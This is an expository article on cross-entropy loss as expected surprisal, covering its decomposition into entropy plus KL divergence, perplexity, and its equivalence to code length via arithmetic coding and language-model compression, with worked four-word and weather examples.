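# Cross-entropy loss as expected surprisal, and its link to maximum likelihood

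## Surprisal, entropy and cross-entropy

Cross-entropy loss is the standard training objective for language models and for most classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs or emails into categories. A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next, and a classifier assigns one to each category an input might belong to. Training compares these probabilities with what actually occurred and adjusts the model so that real outcomes become less surprising on average. This surprise is measured by surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the outcome. Cross-entropy is the average surprisal of real data under the model's probabilities.

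In communication theory, cross-entropy is the average length of a message in a code built on the model's probabilities. In statistics, minimising cross-entropy amounts to maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Both equivalences depend on a few definitions, most of which date from 1948 to 1961.

### Two distributions

Training a model involves two probability distributions over the same set of outcomes. The training examples come from the data distribution, p, which is unknown. For a language model, knowing p would mean knowing the probability of every continuation of every possible text, and developers have only a sample, the documents they collected. The model distribution, q, can be computed for any context from the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

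The assumption that text has a probability distribution is an old one. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated any source of symbols as a stochastic process, which picks each symbol with probabilities that may depend on the symbols before it. His examples included written English, German and Chinese. Language models make the same assumption, but with tokens (words or parts of words) in place of letters.

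### Surprisal

If a model gives probability q(x) to an outcome x, and x then occurs, the surprisal is

$$s(x) = -\log q(x) = \log \frac{1}{q(x)}$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An outcome to which the model gives probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, the result of a fair coin toss has 1, and an outcome with probability one in a thousand has about 10. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. As the probability goes to zero, the surprisal goes to infinity, so a model that gives probability zero to something that then happens incurs an infinite loss.

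Why a logarithm, when 1 − q(x) or 1/q(x) would also be larger for rarer events? The reason that matters for language modelling is that probabilities of successive events multiply, and a logarithm turns the product into a sum. If a happens and then b,

$$-\log q(a, b) = -\log\big[q(a)\,q(b \mid a)\big] = -\log q(a) - \log q(b \mid a)$$

where q(b | a) is the probability of b given that a has happened. The events need not be independent. The surprisals add as long as the model takes the first event into account when it predicts the second. And the logarithm is the only choice that behaves this way: if a continuous function f satisfies f(uv) = f(u) + f(v) for all probabilities u and v, it is a multiple of the logarithm. Shannon put the point in terms of hardware. One extra relay doubles the number of states a group of relays can be in, and it adds exactly 1 to the base-2 logarithm of that number,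 which fits the feeling that two punched cards hold twice as much as one.

The multiple only sets the unit. Shannon's paper uses "bits", a word he took from J. W. Tukey, for logarithms to base 2, and "natural units", now called nats, for logarithms to base e. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Training software nearly always reports loss in nats, while the compression literature nearly always uses bits. Converting between them multiplies every loss by the same constant, so it never changes which of two models has the lower loss.

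### Entropy, cross-entropy and the gap between them

Surprisal is defined for a single outcome. Entropy and cross-entropy are both averages of surprisal over outcomes, but they differ in which distributions they use for the weights and inside the logarithm.

The entropy of the data is the average surprisal of data from p under p itself:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

In the entropy sum, a term with p(x) = 0 counts as zero. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes entropy as the expected surprisal of someone who "assigned the correct probabilities". Entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain. For n possible outcomes, it is at most log n, which it reaches when all outcomes are equally likely.

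Shannon also gave an argument for this particular formula. He asked that a measure of uncertainty be continuous in the probabilities, that it grow with n when n outcomes are equally likely, and that it not depend on whether a choice happens all at once or in stages. His example of the last condition has three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can choose among them directly, or toss a fair coin between the first outcome and the other two, and then, half of the time, choose between those two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The condition is that

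$$H\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\tfrac16\right) = H\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12\,H\left(\tfrac23,\tfrac13\right)$$

and both sides come to about 1.46 bits. Only −Σ p log p, up to a choice of unit, meets all three conditions. Shannon did not lean on this theorem, though. He called it "in no way necessary for the present theory" and expected the definition to earn its place by its consequences.

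Cross-entropy keeps the weights p and puts the model's probabilities inside the logarithm:

$$H(p, q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)$$

The loss is the cross-entropy H(p, q), the average of the model's surprisal −log q(x) weighted by p(x). The program can compute q(x), but p(x) is unknown. Because p only supplies the weights, H(p, q) can be estimated by drawing N examples from p and averaging their surprisals under the model. If the examples were not used to fit the model, this average approaches H(p, q) as N grows, by the law of large numbers. On the training examples, the average is usually lower because the model was fitted to them.

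The KL divergence, after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, is the average difference between the two surprisals:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The decomposition of the loss takes two lines:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x) + \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + D(p \,\|\, q)$$

The first term contains no q, so no change to the model can affect it. Everything that training can reduce is in the second.

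### A four-word example

Suppose only four words are candidates for the next position in a text, and the data distribution over them is p = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0). The fourth word never occurs. An untrained model assigns each word a probability of 1/4.

| Word | p | q | Surprisal under p (bits) | Surprisal under q (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 2 |
| second | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
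| third | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| fourth | 0 | 1/4 | infinite, with weight 0 | 2 |

The entropy is ½ · 1 + ¼ · 2 + ¼ · 2 = 1.5 bits. The cross-entropy is 2 bits, since every word has a surprisal of 2 bits under the uniform model, whatever its frequency. The difference, 0.5 bits, is the KL divergence. Computing it directly gives the same value, ½ log₂ 2 + ¼ log₂ 1 + ¼ log₂ 1 = 0.5. In nats, the three values are about 1.04, 1.39 and 0.35.

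The reverse KL, D(q || p), measures how much more surprising the model's outputs are under p than under q, averaged using the model's probabilities. A quarter of those outputs are the fourth word, which has zero probability under p. The usual conventions, as in TU Berlin's *Relative Entropy (Kullback-Leibler Divergence)*, set 0 · log(0/q) to zero and p · log(p/0) to infinity, so the reverse KL is infinite while the forward KL is half a bit. KL divergence is therefore not symmetric, and it does not obey the triangle inequality either, so "distance" is a poor word for it.

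Forward KL is large when the model gives too little probability to things that occur, while reverse KL is large when the model produces things that do not occur. Cross-entropy training minimises forward KL for a practical reason: it needs only samples from p, whereas reverse KL would need the value of p at whatever the model produced, which is unknown. In practice, the forward KL of a language model also stays finite at each step, because the last stage of the network (the softmax function) turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, and an exponential is never exactly zero.

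### Why the gap is never negative

Could a clever model score below the entropy of the data? Gibbs' inequality rules this out: D(p || q) ≥ 0, with equality only when q = p. The proof needs one fact about the logarithm. Its graph bends downwards, and for any such function the average of the function's values is at most the function's value at the average. This is Jensen's inequality. Apply it to the ratio q(x)/p(x), averaging with weights p over the outcomes that can occur:

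$$-D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{p(x)>0} p(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \;\le\; \log\sum_{p(x)>0} p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \log\sum_{p(x)>0} q(x) \;\le\; \log 1 = 0$$

In the middle expression, p cancels, leaving the total probability that the model assigns to outcomes that can occur, which is at most 1. (If q is zero somewhere that p is not, D is infinite and the inequality holds trivially.) D is zero only if both steps are equalities. Because the logarithm is strictly concave, the first is an equality only if q(x)/p(x) is the same for every outcome that can occur. The second is an equality only if the model assigns no probability to impossible outcomes. Together these conditions force the ratio to be 1.

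The four-word example illustrates both steps. The uniform model puts 3/4 of its probability on words that can occur, and log₂ ¾ is about −0.415, so the chain becomes −0.5 ≤ −0.415 ≤ 0. About 0.415 bits of the half bit of excess loss come from the quarter of its probability that the model puts on the fourth word. The remaining 0.085 bits come from treating the other three words as equally likely when they are not.

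Strimmer Lab's *Relative entropy*, a set of statistics lecture notes, states the same result in terms of scoring rules, which grade probability forecasts. A rule is "proper" if a forecaster's expected penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the true distribution, and Gibbs' inequality is the statement that the logarithmic rule is proper. The notes also warn that when the data are continuous quantities such as heights or pixel intensities, rather than tokens, the sums become integrals over densities. Entropy and cross-entropy then both depend on the units of measurement, although their difference does not.

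### What cross-entropy is not

The model's own entropy, H(q), is one of three quantities that are easy to mistake for the loss. It measures how spread out the model's predictions are and involves no data. In the example it equals the cross-entropy, 2 bits, but only because the model is uniform. A model that gives the four words probabilities (1/8, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2) has a lower entropy, 1.75 bits, so it is more confident by that measure. Its cross-entropy is higher, ½ · 3 + ¼ · 3 + ¼ · 2 = 2.75 bits, because it gives high probability to the wrong words. A low-entropy model can therefore be very bad, and H(q) alone can't show whether it is.

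The notation for cross-entropy, H(p, q), resembles the H(X, Y) that many texts use for joint entropy. Joint entropy measures the uncertainty about two random variables taken together, such as the next word and the one after it, whereas cross-entropy compares two distributions over a single variable. If one word followed p and a second, independent word followed the uniform distribution, their joint entropy would be 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 bits, while the cross-entropy of the same two distributions is 2 bits.

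People confuse cross-entropy with KL divergence partly because older writers used "cross-entropy" as a name for KL divergence, a usage Strimmer Lab calls outdated. Readers still need to know which quantity is meant, because a perfect model has a KL divergence of zero but a cross-entropy equal to the entropy of the data, which is 1.5 bits in the example. For a fixed data distribution, the two differ by a constant, so they rank models identically.

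### From tokens to documents

A language model never outputs the probability of a whole document directly. It outputs a distribution over the next token given the tokens so far. The chain rule of probability connects the two:

$$q(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum, so the surprisal of a document is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens, each in its own context. A three-token document whose tokens received probabilities 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4 has a surprisal of 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 bits, and its probability is 1/64. This identity holds without any assumptions about language, but a special token must mark the end of each document so that the probabilities of documents of all lengths sum to one.

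Averages obey the same rule. For two variables, Shannon proved that the joint entropy is the entropy of the first plus the average entropy of the second once the first is known. The KL divergence splits likewise. Over documents of a fixed length T it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim p}\Big[D\big(p(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where x with the subscript "<t" stands for the tokens before position t. In words: the model's excess surprisal on whole documents is the sum of its excesses at each position, averaged over contexts from the data. That last condition is easy to overlook. When a model writes text of its own, each new token depends on tokens that the model produced, and the loss contains no term for how well it predicts in contexts that only its own mistakes could have created.

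Since longer documents have larger totals, reports usually give the mean surprisal per token. Perplexity is the exponential of that mean:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln q(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

With surprisals in bits, perplexity is 2 rather than e raised to the power of the loss, and the result is the same. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) credits the measure to work on speech recognition by Frederick Jelinek and colleagues in 1977. One can read perplexity as an effective number of choices. In the four-word example, the uniform model has perplexity 4 because it gives all four words equal probability, and the best possible model has perplexity 2 to the power 1.5, or about 2.83. Perplexity carries the same information as the loss on a different scale. Reducing the loss by 0.1 nats lowers perplexity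 by about 10 per cent, whatever its starting value.

Perplexity per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens, which can make comparisons between models misleading. Suppose one model splits a document into 1,000 tokens with a mean surprisal of 2.2 nats. The total surprisal is 2,200 nats and the perplexity is about 9.0. A second model, whose vocabulary splits the same document into 1,250 smaller tokens, might reach the same total. Its mean surprisal would then be 1.76 nats and its perplexity about 5.8, even though it predicted the document no better than the first model.

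Bits per byte removes the problem by dividing the total surprisal, in bits, by the length of the text in bytes:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total surprisal in nats}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}$$

Both models then score 0.72. This figure is still slightly inexact, because most vocabularies can encode the same string as several token sequences, and the usual calculation counts the probability of only one of them. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on the string's surprisal.

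### Where the terms come from

Shannon's 1948 paper supplied entropy and the logarithmic measure, but it did not separately name the surprisal of a single outcome. The word "surprisal" is usually credited to the engineer Myron Tribus and his 1961 textbook *Thermostatics and Thermodynamics*. *How to read probability distributions as statements about process* (2014) follows Tribus in reading −log p as the surprise of an observation and in using the letter S for it. The word seems to be older, since Edward Samson of the Air Force Cambridge Research Center used it in a 1951 report, "Fundamental Natural Concepts of Information Theory", which *ETC: A Review of General Semantics* reprinted in a 1953 issue on information theory.

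Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, aimed to extend Shannon's measure to general probability spaces and apply it to the statistical problem of how hard it is to tell which of two populations a set of data came from. They called the one-directional quantity that now bears their names "information for discrimination" and used "divergence" for the symmetric sum of its two directions, which they noted Harold Jeffreys had already considered for another purpose. Strimmer Lab trace the one-directional quantity, with the opposite sign, to Ludwig Boltzmann's 1878 work on statistical mechanics, and report I. J. Good's view that Alan Turing was the first to make statistical use of it, in codebreaking in 1940 and 1941.

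Kerridge (1961) introduced what is now called cross-entropy, −Σ p log q, in *Inaccuracy and inference*, as the "inaccuracy" of asserting q when p is true. The name was still in use in 1978, when *On generalized measures of relative information and inaccuracy* treated Kullback's measure and Kerridge's as two distinct functions of the same pair of distributions.

"Relative entropy" is the least consistently used of these terms. Most writers now use it to mean KL divergence. Strimmer Lab use it only for Boltzmann's version, which is the KL divergence with a minus sign. Shannon used it for the ratio of a source's entropy to the largest value possible with the same symbols, which in the four-word example would be 1.5/2, or 75 per cent.

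## Cross-entropy as the length of a code

Shannon's 1948 paper was about sending messages, where the surprisal of an outcome in bits is the number of binary digits that a good code uses for it. If an engineer designs a code for the model distribution q and the data come from p, the average code length per outcome is the cross-entropy, apart from a small overhead. A language model with a lower loss is therefore a better text compressor, and researchers have built such compressors and measured the size of the compressed files.

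### Prefix-free codes and the Kraft inequality

A binary code gives each outcome a codeword, which is a string of 0s and 1s. Codewords arrive one after another with no gaps, so the receiver must be able to tell where each one ends. This is possible with a prefix-free code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. In the four-word example, where p = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0), the codewords 0, 10 and 11 for the first three words form a prefix-free code. A receiver who gets 0100110 can only read it as 0, 10, 0, 11, 0.

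A code built for the uniform model would use 00, 01, 10 and 11. In a sample of eight words with exactly the frequencies of p, the first word appears four times and the second and third appear twice each. The code built for p uses 4 · 1 + 2 · 2 + 2 · 2 = 12 bits for the sample, and the uniform code uses 8 · 2 = 16. The difference of 4 bits is half a bit per word, which is the KL divergence in the example.

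The 12-bit code has no codeword for the fourth word, and there is no room to add one, because every longer string already begins with 0, 10 or 11. Short codewords use up room. The Kraft inequality says how much room there is. If ℓ(x) is the length of the codeword for x, every prefix-free code satisfies

$$\sum_x 2^{-\ell(x)} \le 1$$

The inequality holds because each codeword corresponds to an interval between 0 and 1. With "0." in front, a codeword becomes a binary fraction, and its interval contains every number whose binary digits start that way. The codeword 10, for example, covers the numbers from 1/2 up to 3/4. A codeword of length ℓ covers an interval of width 2 to the power −ℓ. Two intervals overlap only if one codeword begins the other, so the intervals of a prefix-free code are separate and their widths add up to at most 1. Conversely, any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality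 has a prefix-free code. To construct it, one lays intervals of the required widths side by side from 0, widest first, and uses the first ℓ binary digits of each interval's starting point as the codeword of length ℓ.

Leon Kraft proved the inequality in 1949. Brockway McMillan showed in 1956 that it holds for every code whose messages can be decoded in only one way, so using only prefix-free codes does not increase the minimum average code length.

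The terms of Kraft's sum are non-negative and add up to at most 1, so they are almost a probability distribution already. If K is their total, then

$$q(x) = \frac{2^{-\ell(x)}}{K}$$

is a proper distribution. The codewords 0, 10 and 11 have K = 1 and imply the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. An engineer who has never thought about probability still commits to a distribution by choosing the codeword lengths. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, describe the correspondence in both directions: an outcome with probability p needs roughly log(1/p) bits, and valid code lengths can serve as probability assignments.

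### The source coding theorem

Solving the last formula for the length gives ℓ(x) = −log₂ q(x) + log₂(1/K). Averaging over the data gives

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\ell(x) = H(p,q) + \log_2\frac{1}{K} = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q) + \log_2\frac{1}{K}$$

The KL divergence is at least zero by Gibbs' inequality, and the last term is at least zero by Kraft's inequality. Therefore, no prefix-free code can have an average length below the entropy of the data.

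Shannon's source coding theorem adds that one can get close. Give each outcome that can occur a codeword of length −log₂ p(x), rounded up to a whole number. Rounding up only shrinks the terms in Kraft's sum, so a code with these lengths exists, and it wastes less than one bit per outcome. The shortest achievable average length L* therefore satisfies

$$H(p) \le L^* < H(p) + 1$$

The same construction works for a code designed for q instead of p. Each outcome x gets a codeword of length −log₂ q(x), rounded up, and the average length under p is between H(p, q) and H(p, q) + 1 bits.

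A compressor that coded each token of a text separately could waste up to one bit on every token, which would make it very inefficient. A token to which the model gives probability 0.99 has a surprisal of 0.0145 bits. A thousand such tokens have a total surprisal of 14.5 bits, but they need at least 1,000 bits if each has its own codeword. Coding the whole text as a single outcome would incur the rounding waste only once, but a table with a codeword for every possible text would be impossibly large.

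### Arithmetic coding

Arithmetic coding finds the codeword for one text without building the table. It still represents the text as an interval between 0 and 1, and needs only the next-token probabilities that a language model already outputs.

Suppose the vocabulary is "rain", "snow" and "sun", and the text is a three-day weather log: sun, sun, rain. For the first day, the model gives "rain" a probability of 0.3, "snow" 0.1 and "sun" 0.6. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 in those proportions, so "rain" gets 0 to 0.3, "snow" gets 0.3 to 0.4, and "sun" gets 0.4 to 1. The first word is "sun", so the encoder keeps the interval from 0.4 to 1.

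After one sunny day, the model's probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The encoder divides the remaining interval in these proportions, and the part for sun runs from 0.58 to 1. After two sunny days the probabilities are 0.25, 0.05 and 0.7, and the part for rain runs from 0.58 to 0.685. The width of this final interval is 0.6 · 0.7 · 0.25 = 0.105, the probability the model gives the whole log. The surprisals of the three words are about 0.74, 0.51 and 2 bits. Their sum is about 3.25 bits, which equals −log₂ 0.105.

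The encoder now needs a short binary string that identifies this interval. It takes the midpoint, 0.6325, which in binary begins 0.10100001. It then rounds the surprisal up to a whole number, adds one, and keeps that many digits after the point. This gives 4 + 1 = 5 digits, so the compressed file is 10100. All numbers that begin with these digits lie between 0.625 and 0.65625, inside the final interval.

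The decoder runs the same model. It reads 10100 as 0.625, sees that this number falls in the part for sun, and writes "sun". It then asks the model for the next probabilities, divides the interval from 0.4 to 1 as the encoder did, and finds 0.625 in the part for sun again. In the third division the number falls in the part for rain. (The decoder must also know when to stop, which is one use of an end-of-document token.)

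The rule for the number of digits always works. Let w be the width of the final interval and ℓ the number of digits kept. Because ℓ is at least log₂(1/w) + 1, the numbers that share those digits span at most w/2. They include the midpoint, so none of them can lie outside the interval. And since rounding up adds less than one bit, the length of the file for a text x satisfies

$$\ell(x) < -\log_2 q(x) + 2$$

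Those two bits are added once for the entire message. They are a large share of a three-word log, but less than 0.1 per cent of a text of 1,000 tokens at 3 bits each. Computers also have to round the interval's endpoints, which makes the code slightly longer. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives this extra length as a term proportional to n · 2^(−B) for n tokens and B-bit arithmetic, which is negligible at 32 or 64 bits.

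The bound holds for every text, so the expected file size is at most H(p, q) + 2 bits, where p and q are distributions over whole texts. Excess loss is therefore the number of extra bits that a sender transmits, on average, by using q when the data follow p.

### From a compressor back to a predictor

Good predictors make good compressors, and Kraft's inequality suggests that the reverse also holds, since every code implies a distribution. But the inequality doesn't establish whether that distribution's next-token probabilities can be computed in a reasonable time. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, October 2026) answers this question for monotone compressors, which preserve order: if one text comes before another in dictionary order, its codeword does too.

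Suppose an efficient next-token predictor has an excess loss of δ bits on whole texts. Arithmetic coding turns it into an efficient monotone compressor whose average code length is at most δ + 2 bits above the entropy. The compressor is monotone because arithmetic coding assigns intervals to texts in dictionary order. Conversely, an efficient monotone compressor whose average code length is within δ bits of the entropy yields an efficient predictor whose excess loss is also at most δ bits.

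For the second direction, a procedure generates text by tossing a fair coin until the results form a valid codeword, then outputting the text that codeword stands for. A text with an ℓ-bit codeword appears with probability at least 2^−ℓ, so its surprisal is at most ℓ bits. (If the tosses never form a codeword, the procedure outputs a neighbouring text, which can only raise that text's probability.) The cross-entropy of the output distribution is therefore no greater than the compressor's average codeword length.

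This procedure produces random texts but does not directly give next-token probabilities. Computing the probability that a text starts with "the cat" by adding up the probabilities of all its continuations would be impractical, because their number grows exponentially with length. Dictionary order makes this sum unnecessary. All texts that start with "the cat" are neighbours in the dictionary, so the bit strings that produce them form one unbroken run. Two binary searches find the ends of the run, and its length as a share of all bit strings is the probability of "the cat". Dividing the probability of "the cat sat", found the same way, by the probability of "the cat" gives the probability of "sat" after "the cat".

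Without order, the construction can fail badly. Mazor and colleagues use a pseudorandom generator, a program g that stretches a random seed of n bits into 2n bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Each text in their data consists of g(x) followed by the seed x. A compressor can keep only x, since the decoder can recompute g(x), so its average code length is n bits, exactly the entropy. An efficient next-token predictor has to predict g(x) first and can do almost no better than it would on 2n coin tosses, so its excess loss is at least close to n bits, a third of the length of the text. If the seed came first, the predictor could compute g(x) from it, so the failure depends on reading from left to right.

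The counterexample works only if one-way functions exist. These are quick to compute, but no efficient program can invert them with more than a negligible chance of success. If they exist, so do pseudorandom generators. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, and much of modern cryptography relies on them, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. If not even a slightly weaker kind of one-way function exists, every efficient compressor for data that a program can generate efficiently yields a good predictor, with a small additional statistical error.

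Trained networks show a similar effect of direction. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, used a cellular automaton, a row of binary cells that all update at once, each by a fixed rule that depends on the cell and its two neighbours. Mathematicians believe that working back from a later row to an earlier one is hard under rule 30. When a transformer predicted later rows from earlier ones, its loss reached the entropy of the data. When a transformer predicted earlier rows from later ones, its loss stayed above the entropy, although the pairs of rows were the same.

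Delétang and colleagues had tried a more direct way of turning a compressor into a predictor. They appended each possible next byte to the text, compressed the result with gzip, and gave more probability to bytes that added less length. Images completed this way were much noisier than those completed by a language model. Mazor and colleagues point out that the method is flawed because code lengths are whole numbers, so the ratio of two probabilities is always a power of two. For a sequence of independent bits with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the best such ratio is 2 to 1. This adds about 0.014 bits of excess loss per bit, so the total excess grows with the length of the text. They also suggest that gzip's lack of order explains why compressors have made poor predictors. That may be true, but gzip is also a far weaker compressor than a large language model, which would be enough to explain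 the noisy images.

### Language models as compressors

For their main experiment, Delétang and colleagues combined arithmetic coding with existing language models, including Meta's Llama 2 and Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. In the figures below, the models processed 2,048 bytes at a time, while gzip and LZMA2 (used by 7zip) compressed each dataset as a whole. The figures give compressed size as a percentage of original size, and the last column adds the model's size to the compressed size, at two bytes per parameter.

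| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

A compression rate of 8.3 per cent is about 0.66 bits per byte, so the rates in the text column are losses in another unit. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, however, so some of its advantage on text may come from training on the articles.

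The results on images and speech are harder to explain that way. Chinchilla was trained on text, yet it compressed images to 48.0 per cent of their original size and speech to 21.0 per cent, compared with 58.5 for the image format PNG and 30.3 for the audio format FLAC. The paper's abstract gives Chinchilla lower figures, 43.4 and 16.4 per cent, but the ranking is the same. Delétang and colleagues attribute the result to in-context learning, in which the model picks up the regularities of an image or recording from the bytes it has already seen. The small transformer, which they had trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images. No compressor shrank random data, as one would expect from Kraft's inequality, because shorter codewords for some strings force longer ones for others.

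In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed conversations between people and chatbots with the open model Mistral 7B. They sorted the conversations by topic and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of add-on weights, for each of ten topics. The matching adapter reduced the average compressed size from 0.18 to 0.09 of the original, while an adapter for the wrong topic reduced it only to 0.13. (They measured the original in tokens at a fixed number of bits each, so these ratios aren't comparable with the rates per byte above.) The entropy of the conversations doesn't depend on the adapter, so the entire saving is a reduction in KL divergence.

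Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, used compression to compare the efficiency of 56 open models. They divided the bits a model saves per token by the logarithm of the computation it needs per token. They built on *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, a 2024 paper which found that models that compress text better also score higher on benchmarks, although the correlation weakens when the text is far from the subject of the tests. The new measure is nearly constant across the sizes of a model family, partly because Yuan and colleagues added an offset to the formula to make it so. This constancy would let developers predict a large model's performance from that of a small one.

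Speed is the main practical obstacle, because the network must run for every token in both compression and decompression. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (Adams, Neubauer and colleagues, 2026) reports a speed of 181 kilobytes per second on an Nvidia A100 processor, using a model with half a billion parameters and compressing files to about 14 per cent of their original size. At that rate a gigabyte takes an hour and a half. In the simplest implementation, the arithmetic coder, not the network, took 97 per cent of the time. Passing the coder only the interval of the actual next token, instead of probabilities for the whole vocabulary, made compression 19 times faster.

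### When the probabilities don't match

The decoder has to divide each interval exactly as the encoder did. Suppose that in the weather example the receiver's computer puts the lower end of sun's interval at 0.4000001 instead of 0.4. Nothing goes wrong at first, but each step narrows the interval and the error doesn't shrink with it. Once the interval is about 0.0000001 wide, which takes about 23 bits of surprisal, or eight tokens at 3 bits each, the error is as large as the interval. The decoder is then likely to pick a wrong token. The model's later predictions depend on that token, so the rest of the text is lost too.

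Errors of this kind are common in practice. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and graphics processors don't guarantee the order. Adler and Tang (2026), in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, compressed 100 Wikipedia articles and 50 short excerpts from Jane Austen's *Emma* on one Apple laptop and decompressed them on another with a different chip, using the same Llama 3.1 model on both. With ordinary arithmetic coding, none of the files decompressed correctly.

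Their remedy is for both the sender and the receiver to split each token into bits and round the probability of each bit to the centre of one of several equal bins. If the sender's probability is so close to the edge of a bin that the receiver's might fall on the other side, the sender adds a "helper" bit to signal that the receiver should use the edge itself. Decoding still failed for every file with a tolerance of 0.001 in the probabilities, but succeeded for all of them with a tolerance of 0.01.

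In a larger test on Wikipedia text, the 0.01 setting raised the compressed size from 7.8 to 24.9 per cent of the original, still smaller than the 46 per cent gzip achieved on the same text. That setting leaves only four bins, so the coder can never give a bit a probability above 87.5 per cent, even when the model's probability is close to 100 per cent. None of this affects the loss as a measure of a model, because a discrepancy that makes a file impossible to decode changes the average surprisal by a negligible amount.

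### The cost of describing the model

One objection, given the last column of the compression table, is that a receiver who doesn't already have Chinchilla needs its 140 gigabytes of parameters before decoding the first file. Compared with LZMA2, Chinchilla saves about 0.147 gigabytes per gigabyte of text, so the savings would match the size of the model only after roughly 950 gigabytes of similar text.

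Whether to count the model's size as part of the code length depends on the question. If the sender and receiver already have the model, as they might already have gzip, it doesn't need to be sent, and the loss on new text is the right measure of file size. But if the claim is that the model has found a short description of its training data, that description has to include the model. Otherwise, a model that simply stored the data would count as compressing it to nothing.

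The most direct way of counting the model is a two-part code. The sender transmits the parameters θ, using L(θ) bits, and then the data under the resulting model:

$$L_{\text{two-part}} = \min_\theta \big\{ L(\theta) - \log_2 q_\theta(\text{data}) \big\}$$

A more complex model takes more bits to describe, so it shortens the total code only if it saves more bits than that on the data. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model that minimises this total. Delétang and colleagues used a two-part code for the last column. With small transformers trained on Wikipedia, they found that each amount of text has a best model size, beyond which extra parameters add more bits than they save.

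Prequential coding avoids sending the parameters at all. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained model and the same training program. The sender codes the first piece of data with the untrained model, the receiver decodes it, and both then train their copies on it. They now have identical, slightly better models, which they use for the second piece, and so on. If θ with subscript i − 1 stands for the parameters after training on the first i − 1 pieces, the total length is

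$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 q_{\theta_{i-1}}(x_i)$$

plus a small constant for the program. This is the sum of the training losses during a single pass through the data, with each loss recorded before the model trains on that piece. A second pass doesn't count, because by then the receiver already has everything.

In the four-word example, the prequential learner gives each word the probability (times seen so far + 1)/(words so far + 4), so it starts with the uniform model and moves towards the observed frequencies. The two-part code first sends how often each word occurs, then codes the words with those frequencies. The table compares the methods' ideal code lengths in bits for messages with exactly the frequencies of p, assuming that the receiver knows the number of words.

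| Code | 8 words | 80 words |
|---|---|---|
| Built for p, known in advance | 12 | 120 |
| Uniform | 16 | 160 |
| Two-part | 19.4 | 136.5 |
| Prequential | 16.1 | 130.0 |

Learning doesn't help on eight words, where both methods produce longer codes than the uniform code. On eighty words, both produce much shorter codes than the uniform code, and the prequential code is only 10 bits longer than one built by someone who knew p. The two-part code is longer than the prequential code in both cases because its second part reserves codewords for messages that the first part has already ruled out. For example, after telling the receiver that the first word occurs exactly forty times, it still reserves codewords for messages in which that word occurs thirty-nine times. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that two-part codes are usually suboptimal, and that using them for neural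 networks has the added difficulty of deciding how precisely to write down each parameter.

In a variational code, the sender and receiver agree in advance on a prior distribution over the parameters, and the sender describes a distribution over good parameter values rather than one exact setting. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) explains that the code length of the model is the KL divergence from that distribution to the prior. A two-part code is the special case in which the distribution shrinks to a single setting, according to *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025).

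Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared two-part, variational and prequential codes on image classification, where the sender transmits the labels and the receiver already has the images. Two-part codes failed to compress the labels at all. Variational codes compressed them, but with models that predicted worse. Prequential codes compressed them well, even for networks with very many parameters. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much information a trained network contains.

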